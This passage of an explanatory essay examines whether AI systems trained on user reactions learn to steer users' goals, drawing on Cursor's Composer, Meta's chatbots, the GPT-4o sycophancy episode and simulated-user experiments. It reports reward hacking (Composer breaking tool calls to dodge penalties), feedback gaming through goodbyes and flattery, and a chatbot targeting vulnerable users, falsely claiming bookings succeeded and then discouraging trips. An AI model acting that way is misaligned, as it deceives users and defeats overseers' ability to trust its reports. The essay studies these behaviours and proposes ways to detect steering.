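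The result also depends on whether the company counts total points or the percentage of positive ratings. If all the disappointed users leave and nobody else does, showing the standard page earns fewer points over five turns than showing the drawn site, 1.84 against 2.5. But 71 percent of its ratings are positive, compared with 50 percent for the drawn site, because the people who would have given bad ratings have left. A company that watched the percentage would think its product had improved. This is the other kind of shift that Krueger and colleagues describe, in which the score rises because the audience has changed.

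Suppose the baker can turn to a rival that makes good hand-drawn sites, and everyone who still wants a drawn site after the first turn moves to that rival. A system that attempted the drawn site gets only 0.5, because its users leave. One that showed the standard page keeps the people it won over and has 1.84 after four more turns. For a company that can't match its rival on drawn sites, competition makes it more valuable to win people over to something else.

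Competition helps if the baker sees the rival's work before she decides. If seeing it cut the chance of winning her over from 40 to 10 percent, the standard page would need 11 later turns to be worthwhile. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of language models competing for audiences, raises the possibility that optimized outputs will increasingly shape what people prefer. It tests its models on simulated audiences and acknowledges that real people have outside knowledge and can punish a model for making things up. A baker who already knows what a good hand-drawn site looks like has a similar advantage.

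Better models are the most convincing answer, at least for any one goal. If the system could make an acceptable drawn site 90 percent of the time, it would lose half a point by showing the standard page and never make up the loss. Even at 80 percent, making up the loss would take 11 later turns. Models have been improving fast, so many of today's differences in how easily they can meet different goals may not last.

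But people's ambitions tend to grow too. Once ink drawings are easy, the baker may want an animated street map, with loaves that disappear from the window as they sell out, and the system may manage that only half the time. The incentive to change the baker's goal would then apply to the animated map.

A better model also benefits people only if they ask for the harder thing. Li points out that users who have learned to avoid a task may not discover that a new model can do it, so a test on those users can miss the improvement. Suppose that 40 percent of bakers have stopped asking for hand-drawn sites, and a new model raises the success rate on those sites from 50 to 90 percent. Overall satisfaction rises by 24 percentage points, rather than the 40 it would have risen if everyone were still asking. If all the bakers had stopped asking, the test would show no improvement, and the company might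 reasonably decide that hand-drawn sites weren't worth working on.

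## What have systems trained on user reactions learned to do?

An incentive to change users' goals can exist without any system learning to act on it. Several companies now train on real users' reactions, and some have published what their systems learned, including tricks the companies had to correct. A system trained this way might avoid hard work or get better reactions without doing better work, but neither counts as steering unless it also changes what the user wants.

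### When code completion stays quiet

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete system, Tab, on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts:

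- Expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A system that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

After this training, Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If programmers typed as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the training mostly removed suggestions they would have rejected.

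Withholding a suggestion avoids hard work, but it is reasonable because the programmer can keep typing what she had in mind. A low chance of acceptance also doesn't always mean the code is hard to write, since sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what she will do next.

A system can also raise its acceptance rate while hiding some suggestions that users would have accepted. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied 535 programmers at Microsoft who used GitHub Copilot, another code assistant. The researchers designed a filter to hide suggestions that people would probably reject, and tested it on past data. At one setting, it would have hidden 52.9 percent of suggestions. Programmers had rejected 91.3 percent of those and accepted the rest.

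On these figures, the acceptance rate would rise from 22.5 to about 38 percent without any suggestion getting better. The filter would also hide about a fifth of the suggestions that people had accepted. (The paper puts the new rate at 45.6 percent, but its formula leaves out most of those lost suggestions.)

The researchers then looked at what might happen if a system used predicted acceptance to choose between suggestions. They took correct solutions to 164 Python problems and made versions of each that stopped after every token (a word or part of a word), from the first token to the complete answer. For each problem, a model trained on the Copilot data picked the version it predicted programmers would be most likely to accept.

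Given only the problem description, the model picked short, medium and complete versions about equally often. Once at least the first line of the solution was in place, it picked something in the shortest fifth for over 60 problems, compared with about 33 if its picks were evenly spread. For at least 40 problems, it picked a single token.

Short fragments are more likely than longer solutions to suit the programmer. If each line of a seven-line solution has an independent 90 percent chance of suiting her, all seven will suit her only 48 percent of the time.

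The test has limits. The model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short, and the numerical summaries of code it relied on may have added another bias. No programmer saw the fragments, and the researchers didn't train a code generator on the scores. Even if they had, a system that offered one token at a time would still help programmers write the code they wanted, although very slowly.

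### How Composer avoided bad scores

Cursor also makes Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how they trained it on users' responses and released a new version as often as every five hours. They report two ways it learned to avoid bad scores.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to do things like read a file. The team had been throwing out training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received the penalty for failing. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

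The second was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. It therefore learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The team did want it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. The rate of edits would have plummeted if the team hadn't noticed the decline and changed the reward.

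Both tricks let Composer avoid hard work. It learned them from real users of a working product, so they are better evidence than a toy example, but neither suggests that users came to want anything different. Someone who asks for a risky change to their code and gets a question back presumably still wants the change.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a model's cheating is more likely to be caught when it serves real users, because people trying to get something done are less forgiving than a benchmark. They say each attempt to cheat therefore reveals a flaw that developers can fix. This is plausible for broken commands, but users whose goals had changed would have no problem to report. In a live test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. Both measures would also improve if users came to want whatever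 Composer could easily produce.

### Why feedback can encourage questions or discourage them

Meta had the opposite problem with the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to predict which replies would get a thumbs-up. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a character's early clarifying question, then gave one to the concrete answer that came later. The model therefore favoured long-winded answers over questions.

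The calculation behind Tab's threshold helps explain both results. Suppose asking a question scores zero, a good attempt at the task gains R, and a bad attempt loses L. Attempting the task then scores better on average than asking only when the chance of success is above L ÷ (R + L). The first row below uses Tab's simplified reward, and the other two use invented rewards.

| Reward for a good attempt | Penalty for a bad attempt | Attempting beats asking when the chance of success is above |
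|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0% |

Composer could lose points for a bad edit, so on risky tasks it scored better by asking a question. A model that only predicts thumbs-up is closer to the last row, where an answer might gain points but can't lose any. In both cases, the feedback neither rewarded a question for leading to a better answer later nor penalized it for taking the user's time. The real rewards are more complicated, and neither company has published its full formula.

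A website builder with Composer's incentive might keep asking the baker about fonts and never draw a loaf. One with the incentive in Meta's thumbs-up model would choose the fonts, layout and photographs without asking, and the finished page would give her more to anchor on.

A model trained to ask questions in some tasks can also start asking them in others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained partly on tasks in which it had to ask a simulated user for missing information. It then started asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The developers added one automatic grader that penalised needless follow-ups and another that penalised withholding an answer, for instance by asking for clarification when the model could have answered.

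Nie and colleagues found other problems with the thumbs-up. People tended to give it at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thank you or good night, so the signal also favoured flattery. The share of positive reactions differed so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could predict a reaction from the activity rather than the reply.

Meta therefore used these predictions only to help rank candidate replies for the training data, rather than training its characters directly on them. The paper is good evidence of what a thumbs-up would reward, but it doesn't show a chatbot learning to avoid questions.

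### Hearts and goodbyes

Another team at Meta did train directly on predicted reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart that people can add to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The team chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were somewhat more likely to still use the chatbot in their second week.

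Researchers trained three versions of a chatbot, each giving a different weight to predicted heart reactions, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. A separate model scored helpfulness.

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

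According to the paper's introduction, the training increased hearts by up to 28 percent while maintaining helpfulness, but this is hard to reconcile with the last column.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, most often when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also ended replies with about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?"

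The goodbyes are a clear case of gaming feedback, but they can't account for most of the extra hearts. Even if adding a goodbye doubled a message's chance of getting a heart, the increase in goodbyes from 0.72 to 2.8 percent of replies would raise the total number of hearts by only about 2 percent. Han and colleagues think a more cheerful tone contributed to the rest. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Many people may just like a cheerful chatbot. The team didn't measure users' goals, so we can't tell from the results whether anyone came to want a different kind of conversation.

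### Sycophancy bends the other way

The best-known case of training on user feedback going wrong is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI later said the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, used fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

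This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That could reduce flattery that users tire of, but optimizing for the longer term can also increase what a system gains by changing users' goals.

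*PRISM-X* (2026) provides more evidence that people reward sycophancy. In its experiments, fine-tuning on people's preferences made models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People then preferred responses with those qualities, so another round of training on their judgments could strengthen both tendencies.

A sycophantic system adapts its responses to please the user, whereas a system that steers shifts the user's preferences toward what it tends to produce. Suppose one baker wants ink drawings on her website and another wants photographs. A sycophantic website builder tells each that her idea is brilliant, while one that steers moves both toward the same template.

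Sycophancy and steering can overlap. A sycophantic conversation might turn someone's passing urge to quit their job into a firm plan. Their goal would have changed, but in a direction they had suggested. A system could also use flattery to steer, for example by praising the first baker's taste as soon as she accepts the template.

### What happens when simulated users can be manipulated

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training can make a chatbot manipulative. A language model played the user, because repeatedly training a manipulative chatbot on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. It rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot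 on them, and repeated the process. They mostly used Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model with safety training, but also saw harmful behaviour emerge in Google's Gemma 2 models. All of these models are weak by today's standards.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use, and gave it high ratings when it encouraged the habit. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds of training. When only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice.

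The chatbot had notes describing the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent, but it could also learn from a less obvious clue. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the only clue to who was vulnerable was whether they liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to target the vulnerable ones even faster.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 percent vulnerable users. Mixing in safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

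The therapy chatbot was gaming feedback from people who already wanted encouragement. Two of the other settings come closer to changing users' goals. In one, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as trying online bingo when they worried it could lead to a gambling problem. The researchers set up the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience and could give higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

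The incentive resembles the one in the baker's example, and here the system learned to act on it. But the researchers built in the higher ratings, which they acknowledge was unrealistic. A simulated decision to try bingo also falls short of a lasting change in what a person wants.

In the other setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed every time. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to lie that the booking had gone through, and sometimes to question the plan, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

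The researchers then had another model filter out training conversations it judged harmful. This stopped the chatbot from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is harder for a filter to catch, because raising a concern about the weather, for example, can be good advice.

A system that discourages users from wanting what they asked for because it can't do it would be steering them toward what is easy. But Williams and colleagues counted the chatbot's attempts to discourage users and didn't report whether users stopped wanting the trip. Their setup may also have encouraged the tactic, because every error message told the chatbot not to suggest the booking after an error. They call all of this feedback gaming, and think the term "tampering" fits deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to a user's preferences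 or values.

The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten became unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harmful behaviour, so the experiments provide little evidence about longer conversations. Simulated users may also be unreliable for predicting how real people respond. In *PRISM-X*, they were more sycophantic and more similar to one another than real people were, and their feedback developed differently over several turns.

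### Has this training changed what anyone wants?

| Behaviour | Source of the reactions | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Tab shows nothing when rejection is likely | Real users | Avoiding hard work, by design |
| Acceptance model prefers short fragments of code | Real users, but no code generator trained on its scores | Would reward avoiding hard work |
| Composer breaks tool calls or asks questions to escape penalties | Real users | Gaming feedback to avoid hard work |
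| Thumbs-up model prefers long answers and flattery | Real users, but no direct training on its scores | Would reward gaming feedback |
| Meta AI says goodbye too often | Real users | Gaming feedback |
| GPT-4o flatters and agrees | Real users, among other signals | Gaming feedback |
| Therapy chatbot targets vulnerable users | Simulated users | Gaming feedback |
| Advice chatbot leaves out the drawbacks | Simulated users | Gaming feedback by changing a decision |
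| Booking chatbot discourages the trip | Simulated users | Avoiding failure by trying to change a goal |

None of these cases shows that training taught a system to change what real people want, and no known study from 2026 does either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that, among real conversations with AI, those a classifier flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs-ups than conversations overall. Training on those ratings could encourage more such conversations, but the researchers didn't test that. A conversation can also disempower someone without changing what they want.

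The lack of evidence that these systems change users' goals is only mildly reassuring, because the companies weren't looking for such changes. They found the tricks by tracking things like edits and goodbyes, and none reports asking users what they wanted before and after using the system.

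## When is a changed goal still the user's own?

If a company asked its users what they wanted before and after using its system, and found that many had changed their minds, it would still have to work out whether anything had gone wrong. Students hope a good teacher will change what they want to read, and authors thank editors for talking them out of the book they set out to write. A client who hires a designer is partly paying for someone who will tell her that the wobbly map is a bad idea.

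Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They cite the philosopher John Dewey, who held that people form provisional goals while they act and adjust them to what happens. Tools affect those goals by making some actions easy and others hard. Even a pencil would have influenced the baker's site, probably toward hand-drawn loaves.

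We need some way to tell good changes from bad ones. *Who's in Charge?* uses one to classify real conversations. Under its instructions, an AI has not distorted someone's values if the person reflects on the AI's view, takes it in thoughtfully and feels that the new position is authentically theirs. Nor has the AI distorted their values if it helps them put into words a value they already held. These exclusions are sensible, but the first depends on how the person feels about the change, and someone an AI had influenced very successfully would presumably feel fine about it.

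### Sour grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, called this an adaptive preference, meaning a preference people form because they believe something is out of reach. He was criticizing utilitarian theory insofar as it judges outcomes by how well they satisfy people's wants. Such a theory implies that keeping the grapes from the fox leaves him no worse off. Elster objects in the title chapter that the fox calls the grapes sour only because he thinks he can't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him. Richard Holton adds in a preface to the 2016 edition that if people's wants adapted without limit, any outcome would satisfy them and the theory would give no guidance. A developer who trains a model on user satisfaction has the same problem, because if users came to want whatever the model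 produced, their satisfaction couldn't show which outputs were better.

When the baker gave up asking for ink drawings, she still wanted them. Suppose a few weeks later she says hand-drawn sites look childish. If she would say so even if the tool drew well, she has changed her mind on the merits. If she says so because the tool draws badly, this is sour grapes. Sour grapes differs from anchoring, which doesn't require her to believe that anything is out of reach.

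Her case is in one way worse than the fox's, because he couldn't reach the grapes. An illustrator could draw her site today, and a better model might manage it next month, so she would be adapting her wants to the limits of one tool at one time. This is only a possibility, since none of the experiments on drawing, writing or coding tested whether people stop wanting things they don't ask for.

Elster did not object to conscious character planning, in which people know their options are limited and deliberately adjust what they want. Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster never properly explained how this differs from adaptive preference formation, and proposes that the difference is covert influence. An influence is covert if it can explain someone's preference only while it stays hidden from them. Colburn borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single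 frames of ice-cream adverts during a film. The audience want ice cream and think it's because ice cream is nice. Anyone who learns about the adverts has to find another reason for wanting it or disown the craving.

The baker is planning her character if she says, "I can't afford an illustrator, so I'm going to learn to like this page." If she says instead that ink drawings look childish, someone could point out that she began to think so on the day the tool botched them. She might then give a better reason, or she might ask again for the ink drawings of her loaves.

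Anchoring is harder to classify. Warning people about biased autocomplete did not reduce its effect on their opinions, so the influence didn't depend on hiding the bias. But most of those people denied that it had affected them, so they may not have known what shaped their opinions.

Some philosophers think Elster was too critical of adaptive preferences. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many of them are fully rational, and that a person's own appraisal of a preference can separate the good ones from the bad. *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (Sandven, 1999) denies that adjusting one's wants to what is possible conflicts with autonomy. This seems right for at least some bakers. Someone who has a shop to run and wants only what she can have by Friday is not obviously less free than someone who longs for ink.

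### Four standards for one baker

The baker now wants the standard page. We could judge whether it is right for her by what she wanted before she saw it, what she wants now, what she would choose after seeing a fair range of well-made sites, or how she thinks her wants should change. Suppose she told a friend at the start that she would happily change her mind for any reason she could see and accept.

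| Why she wants the standard page | Goal before | Goal now | Choice from a fair range | Her own rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She learned that customers need the opening hours | Drawn | Standard | Standard | Standard |
| The first page anchored her | Drawn | Standard | Drawn | Drawn |
| The tool drew badly, so she decided drawings look childish | Drawn | Standard | Drawn | Drawn |
| She couldn't get a drawn site and deliberately taught herself to like the page | Drawn | Standard | Drawn | Standard |

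The table assumes that seeing good examples of each style would undo the anchoring and the sour grapes, which it might not.

Holding the baker to her original goal protects her from steering, but it also stops her from learning. In the top row, her customers would have to search a wobbly map for the opening hours. Using her current goal lets her learn but doesn't protect her from steering, because every row meets it, just as every row would get a thumbs-up.

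A fair range of options separates discovery from anchoring, but someone has to choose the options and put one of the sites first. The range can also leave out costs that matter. The baker in the bottom row would take a drawn site if it were free, but it isn't, and she has accepted that. Some people may not have an answer at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) points out that people's preferences can be incomplete when the values involved are hard to compare. A system that treats one option as best may then push them toward an answer they haven't reached.

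The baker's own rule works best for the case in the table's bottom row, but a bad influence could have shaped that rule too. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to stop having such disobedient desires. Her view of what she ought to want deserves distrust, rather than her reluctance to do the dishes. After a year of using polished templates, the baker might similarly conclude that people like her shouldn't have ideas about design. Colburn therefore requires that people would endorse their values on reflection, and that this reflection is free of influences, such as covert ones, that stop them deciding for themselves.

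Another approach focuses less on which goal the baker has than on whether she can still change it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI could act on a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing their capacity to revise it. Its criteria are whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences and can refuse or leave. By this test, her new goal might be acceptable if she could easily go back to ink next spring, and less so if the website builder made that expensive.

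### A model in which the user can change

Carroll and colleagues modeled the problem mathematically in their 2024 paper. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly observes a situation, acts and receives a reward set by a fixed rule. In their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, the reward also depends on the person's state of mind, including their wants, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

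If people rate each turn by the standards they hold at the time, the system's total score is:

- Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), added up over turns t = 0 to H − 1

Here sₜ is the situation at turn t, aₜ is what the system does, H is the number of turns and θₜ is the person's state of mind. R is the rating that someone in that state would give.

A user's preferences may change between the turns they rate. If a developer assumes the preferences are fixed, training can reward the system for changing those preferences.

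In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want. He rates the first batch −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later batch +100. The system breaks even after two turns and is ahead after three. No behaviour is best for both the old Bob and the new one, because only the new Bob wants the theories. We can't work out from the ratings which Bob to listen to. Carroll and colleagues show that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Likewise, the baker's numbers could be the same whether she made a discovery or was anchored.

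Sticking with what people wanted at the start can fail, even though it may seem safer. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek most wants to be a poet but will hate it if he becomes one. A system that maximises the ratings of his original self pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he gets. It changes what he wants even though his new wants don't count towards what it maximises.

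Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment, meaning eight ways to decide whose ratings count:

| Notion | Whose ratings count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each turn | Rewards changing people so that they give higher ratings, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | Ignores earlier objections, so changing Bob pays even over one turn |
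| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old wants, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people do better than that, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each turn, but the system must leave the natural course of their wants alone | Often permits only doing nothing |
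| Myopic reward | The person at this turn, ignoring later ones | Can still reward clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still lead people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each of whom must find the system at least as good as no system | Often permits only doing nothing |

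Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of language models on human comparisons resembles both final and myopic reward. The baker's earlier goal corresponds to initial reward, and her current goal corresponds to final reward. Her choice from a fair range would be a kind of privileged reward. Her own rule has no direct counterpart, a limitation they acknowledge, because people in the model rate what the system does and can't rate a change from one set of wants to another.

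ParetoUD is the most cautious option in the paper, but it may not be cautious enough for the baker. In the earlier five-turn example, with its invented numbers, a system that opened with the standard page still produced an average of 1.2 acceptable drawn sites. By her original standards, that is better than nothing but worse than the 2.5 she would have got from a system that kept trying. A baker who wanted standard pages would also be better off than with nothing, so steering her passes ParetoUD's test.

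ParetoUD also rules out a behaviour if another permitted behaviour is at least as good for every version of her and better for at least one. That doesn't help here, because attempting the drawn site is better for the original baker and worse for the converted one. If she would otherwise have hired a good illustrator, even the system that kept trying would fail the test, because it would leave her original self worse off than having no system. The result depends heavily on what would have happened without the AI, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard to determine in practice.

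### Replies and proposed limits

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and that a practical system has to influence people responsibly. They propose limits on how it may change someone. For example, it shouldn't create too much conflict between a person's passing wants, goals, identity and values. At the end, the person should also approve of how things went.

That last requirement has the same weakness as final reward, because an anchored baker would approve. Kanwal and Tran combine it with protection against manipulation, but somebody has to set the limits, and the system has to infer wants and beliefs that nobody can observe directly. Their proposal is a sketch that they have not tested.

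To address the incentive to persuade users to give easier instructions, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that compare outcomes only under the same instructions. Such a system would rank a good drawn site above a bad one, and a good standard page above a bad one, but it would not rank a request for one kind against a request for the other. It would therefore gain nothing by persuading the baker to change her request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it remains unclear how to build this at scale, and even a system built this way could still anchor her by accident.

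### What lasts after people stop using AI?

The preference shifts that Simon and colleagues tracked disappeared within a week. If changes caused by AI faded as quickly, fewer people would keep goals they didn't choose. A few studies have retested people after removing the AI, but they measured ideas, judgments or skills rather than people's goals for their own projects.

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 students do creative tasks every day for a week, such as listing unusual uses for a pen. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days, and 31 of them used ChatGPT on the days in between. All the students did one more task alone about a month later. The table shows how similar the ideas in each group were, on a measure where 1 means identical.

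| | No ChatGPT | ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, everyone alone | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7, everyone alone | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, everyone alone | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Most of the extra similarity disappeared when the students stopped using ChatGPT, but some was still there a month later. The researchers say the boost to creativity had gone by day 7. The evidence for lasting similarity is thin, because the final test used only one object, a sponge, and another measure of how spread out the ideas were showed no narrowing on day 7. The students may have remembered the kind of answer ChatGPT gives, which is different from wanting to give it.

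Moral judgments may change for longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to lower people's high ratings and raise their low ones. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the acts again. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating on the nine-point scale was 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 straight after it and 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed in moral terms fell by 0.2 points over the same period, which was not a significant change.

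Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people give them again, and this chatbot always pushed in that direction, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation. They emphasise that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the difference between the two later ratings was small enough to be chance. People found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which the researchers take to mean that people didn't notice the influence. An ordinary website builder has no instructions to change anyone's mind, so its effect might be much weaker.

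Using an AI can also make people more willing to use one again. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to choose a human or an AI to talk to about an emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to one. After five minutes with an AI, people were more willing to choose one in future, including those who had asked for a human. Yet only people who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. If this keeps people coming back, each conversation's influence may need to last only until the next one.

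Some lasting effects look useful. In *Stop Writing for Me* (2026), an AI asked actors questions about their characters. After the researchers removed it, the actors said they still tended to ask themselves similar questions, with an average score of 4.87 out of 7. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the benefit of AI help carried over to questions people answered without it. But those questions came straight after the task and covered the same material, so they are a poor measure of lasting skill.

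The actors' new habit shows why a lasting change isn't necessarily harmful. If the baker learned from a standard page that her customers need the opening hours, she should still know that in a month. A brief change can do more damage than a lasting one if she publishes the wrong site before the change fades.

Even if the baker still likes the page in a month, she might not approve of how she came to want it. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand. By then, she will have published the page and shown it to her customers, and she may like it partly because it's hers.

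If the baker's new goal fades, that doesn't prove the AI misled her, because people's standards change anyway. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) found that people's criteria for judging ideas shifted between two rounds of ratings. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes of mind, which an AI should follow, from random variation in people's answers, which it should ignore. If the baker asks for ink again next month, she may have recovered her old goal, or she may just be tired of the three boxes.

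## How could steering of users' goals be detected?

Steering is a tendency across many people, so one baker's change of mind can't show whether an AI website builder steers its users. Detecting it requires measuring both susceptibility and selection. Susceptibility is how far a randomly assigned first output moves users' goals. Selection is how much more often the system shows outputs that favor goals that are easier to satisfy, compared with a reference version such as the same model before its developer trained it on user satisfaction.

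Steering needs both, so if either is zero, the builder steers nobody.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of bakers who first see a standard page want a standard page a month later, compared with 35 percent of those who first see a hand-drawn site. Susceptibility is the difference, 25 percentage points. If satisfaction training makes the builder open with a standard page 80 percent of the time instead of 60 percent, selection is 20 percentage points.

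| Version | Opens with a standard page | Bakers who end up wanting one |
|---|---|---|
| Before satisfaction training | 60% | 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 35 = 50% |
| After satisfaction training | 80% | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 35 = 55% |

The training has moved 5 percent of bakers, which is the product of the two quantities (0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05).

Researchers have measured something close to susceptibility on other platforms. *Performative Power* (2022) uses search advertising data in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first raised clicks by 0.0048 per showing, or about 21 percent. A later overview, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes performative power as a platform's ability to steer its users and notes that investigators can estimate it before or after a change. But a platform can have this power without using it in any particular direction, and people may click the top ad without any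 change in what they want.

### A test from first request to final choice

A full test of the website builder would have five steps:

1. Ask each baker what she wants before she sees any output.
2. Randomly choose whether her first page is standard or hand-drawn, and make both equally good.
3. Measure how easily the system makes each kind, without using the bakers' ratings.
4. A month later, offer her a finished site of each kind, free and equally well made, and give her the one she picks.
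5. Run the test again with the first page left to the system, giving some bakers the model from before satisfaction training and others the model from after it.

The pages in the second step have to be equally good because a baker who sees a botched drawing may simply learn that the tool can't draw. For the third step, the system could attempt each kind of page a few hundred times from fixed briefs while outside judges count the acceptable results. The bakers' own ratings are unsuitable because bakers who have come to like standard pages will rate them more generously, making those pages look easier to produce than they are.

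Shi and colleagues ran into two problems that the fourth step is meant to avoid. They first asked people about their future choices right after a conversation, and worried that the answers reflected only what had just happened. Waiting a month helps with this. They also wondered whether some people asked for one kind of partner in the hope of getting the other. Giving each baker the site she picks helps with that.

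Every baker has seen both kinds of site by the time they make the final choice. If the two groups still choose differently, anchoring is a more likely reason than discovery. Whether the change is bad for the bakers depends on which version of their goals we use to judge the system.

The test needs several dozen pairs of styles, because a system could favour standard pages either because they are easy to make or because they are common in training data. In some pairs, the style that is easier to make should be the rarer one. For example, a bare page of text may be easier to make than a standard business page but less common among business sites.

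Kanwal and Tran also propose comparing how people's preferences develop under a new system and a reference one. They suggest measuring the distance between the two sets of preferences or, if those can't be observed, between people's actions in the same fixed situation, such as the final choice between two sites. But moving 5 percent of bakers toward ink would produce about the same distance as moving 5 percent toward standard pages, so a test for steering also has to record which way people moved.

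### How many bakers would it take?

Researchers usually plan a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level. To detect a rise from 50 to 55 percent, the number of bakers needed for each version is:

- 7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

So the fifth step needs answers from about 1,600 bakers per version. If only one in ten answers a month later, the company has to invite 16,000 per version. Detecting a 2-point shift would take almost 10,000 answers per version.

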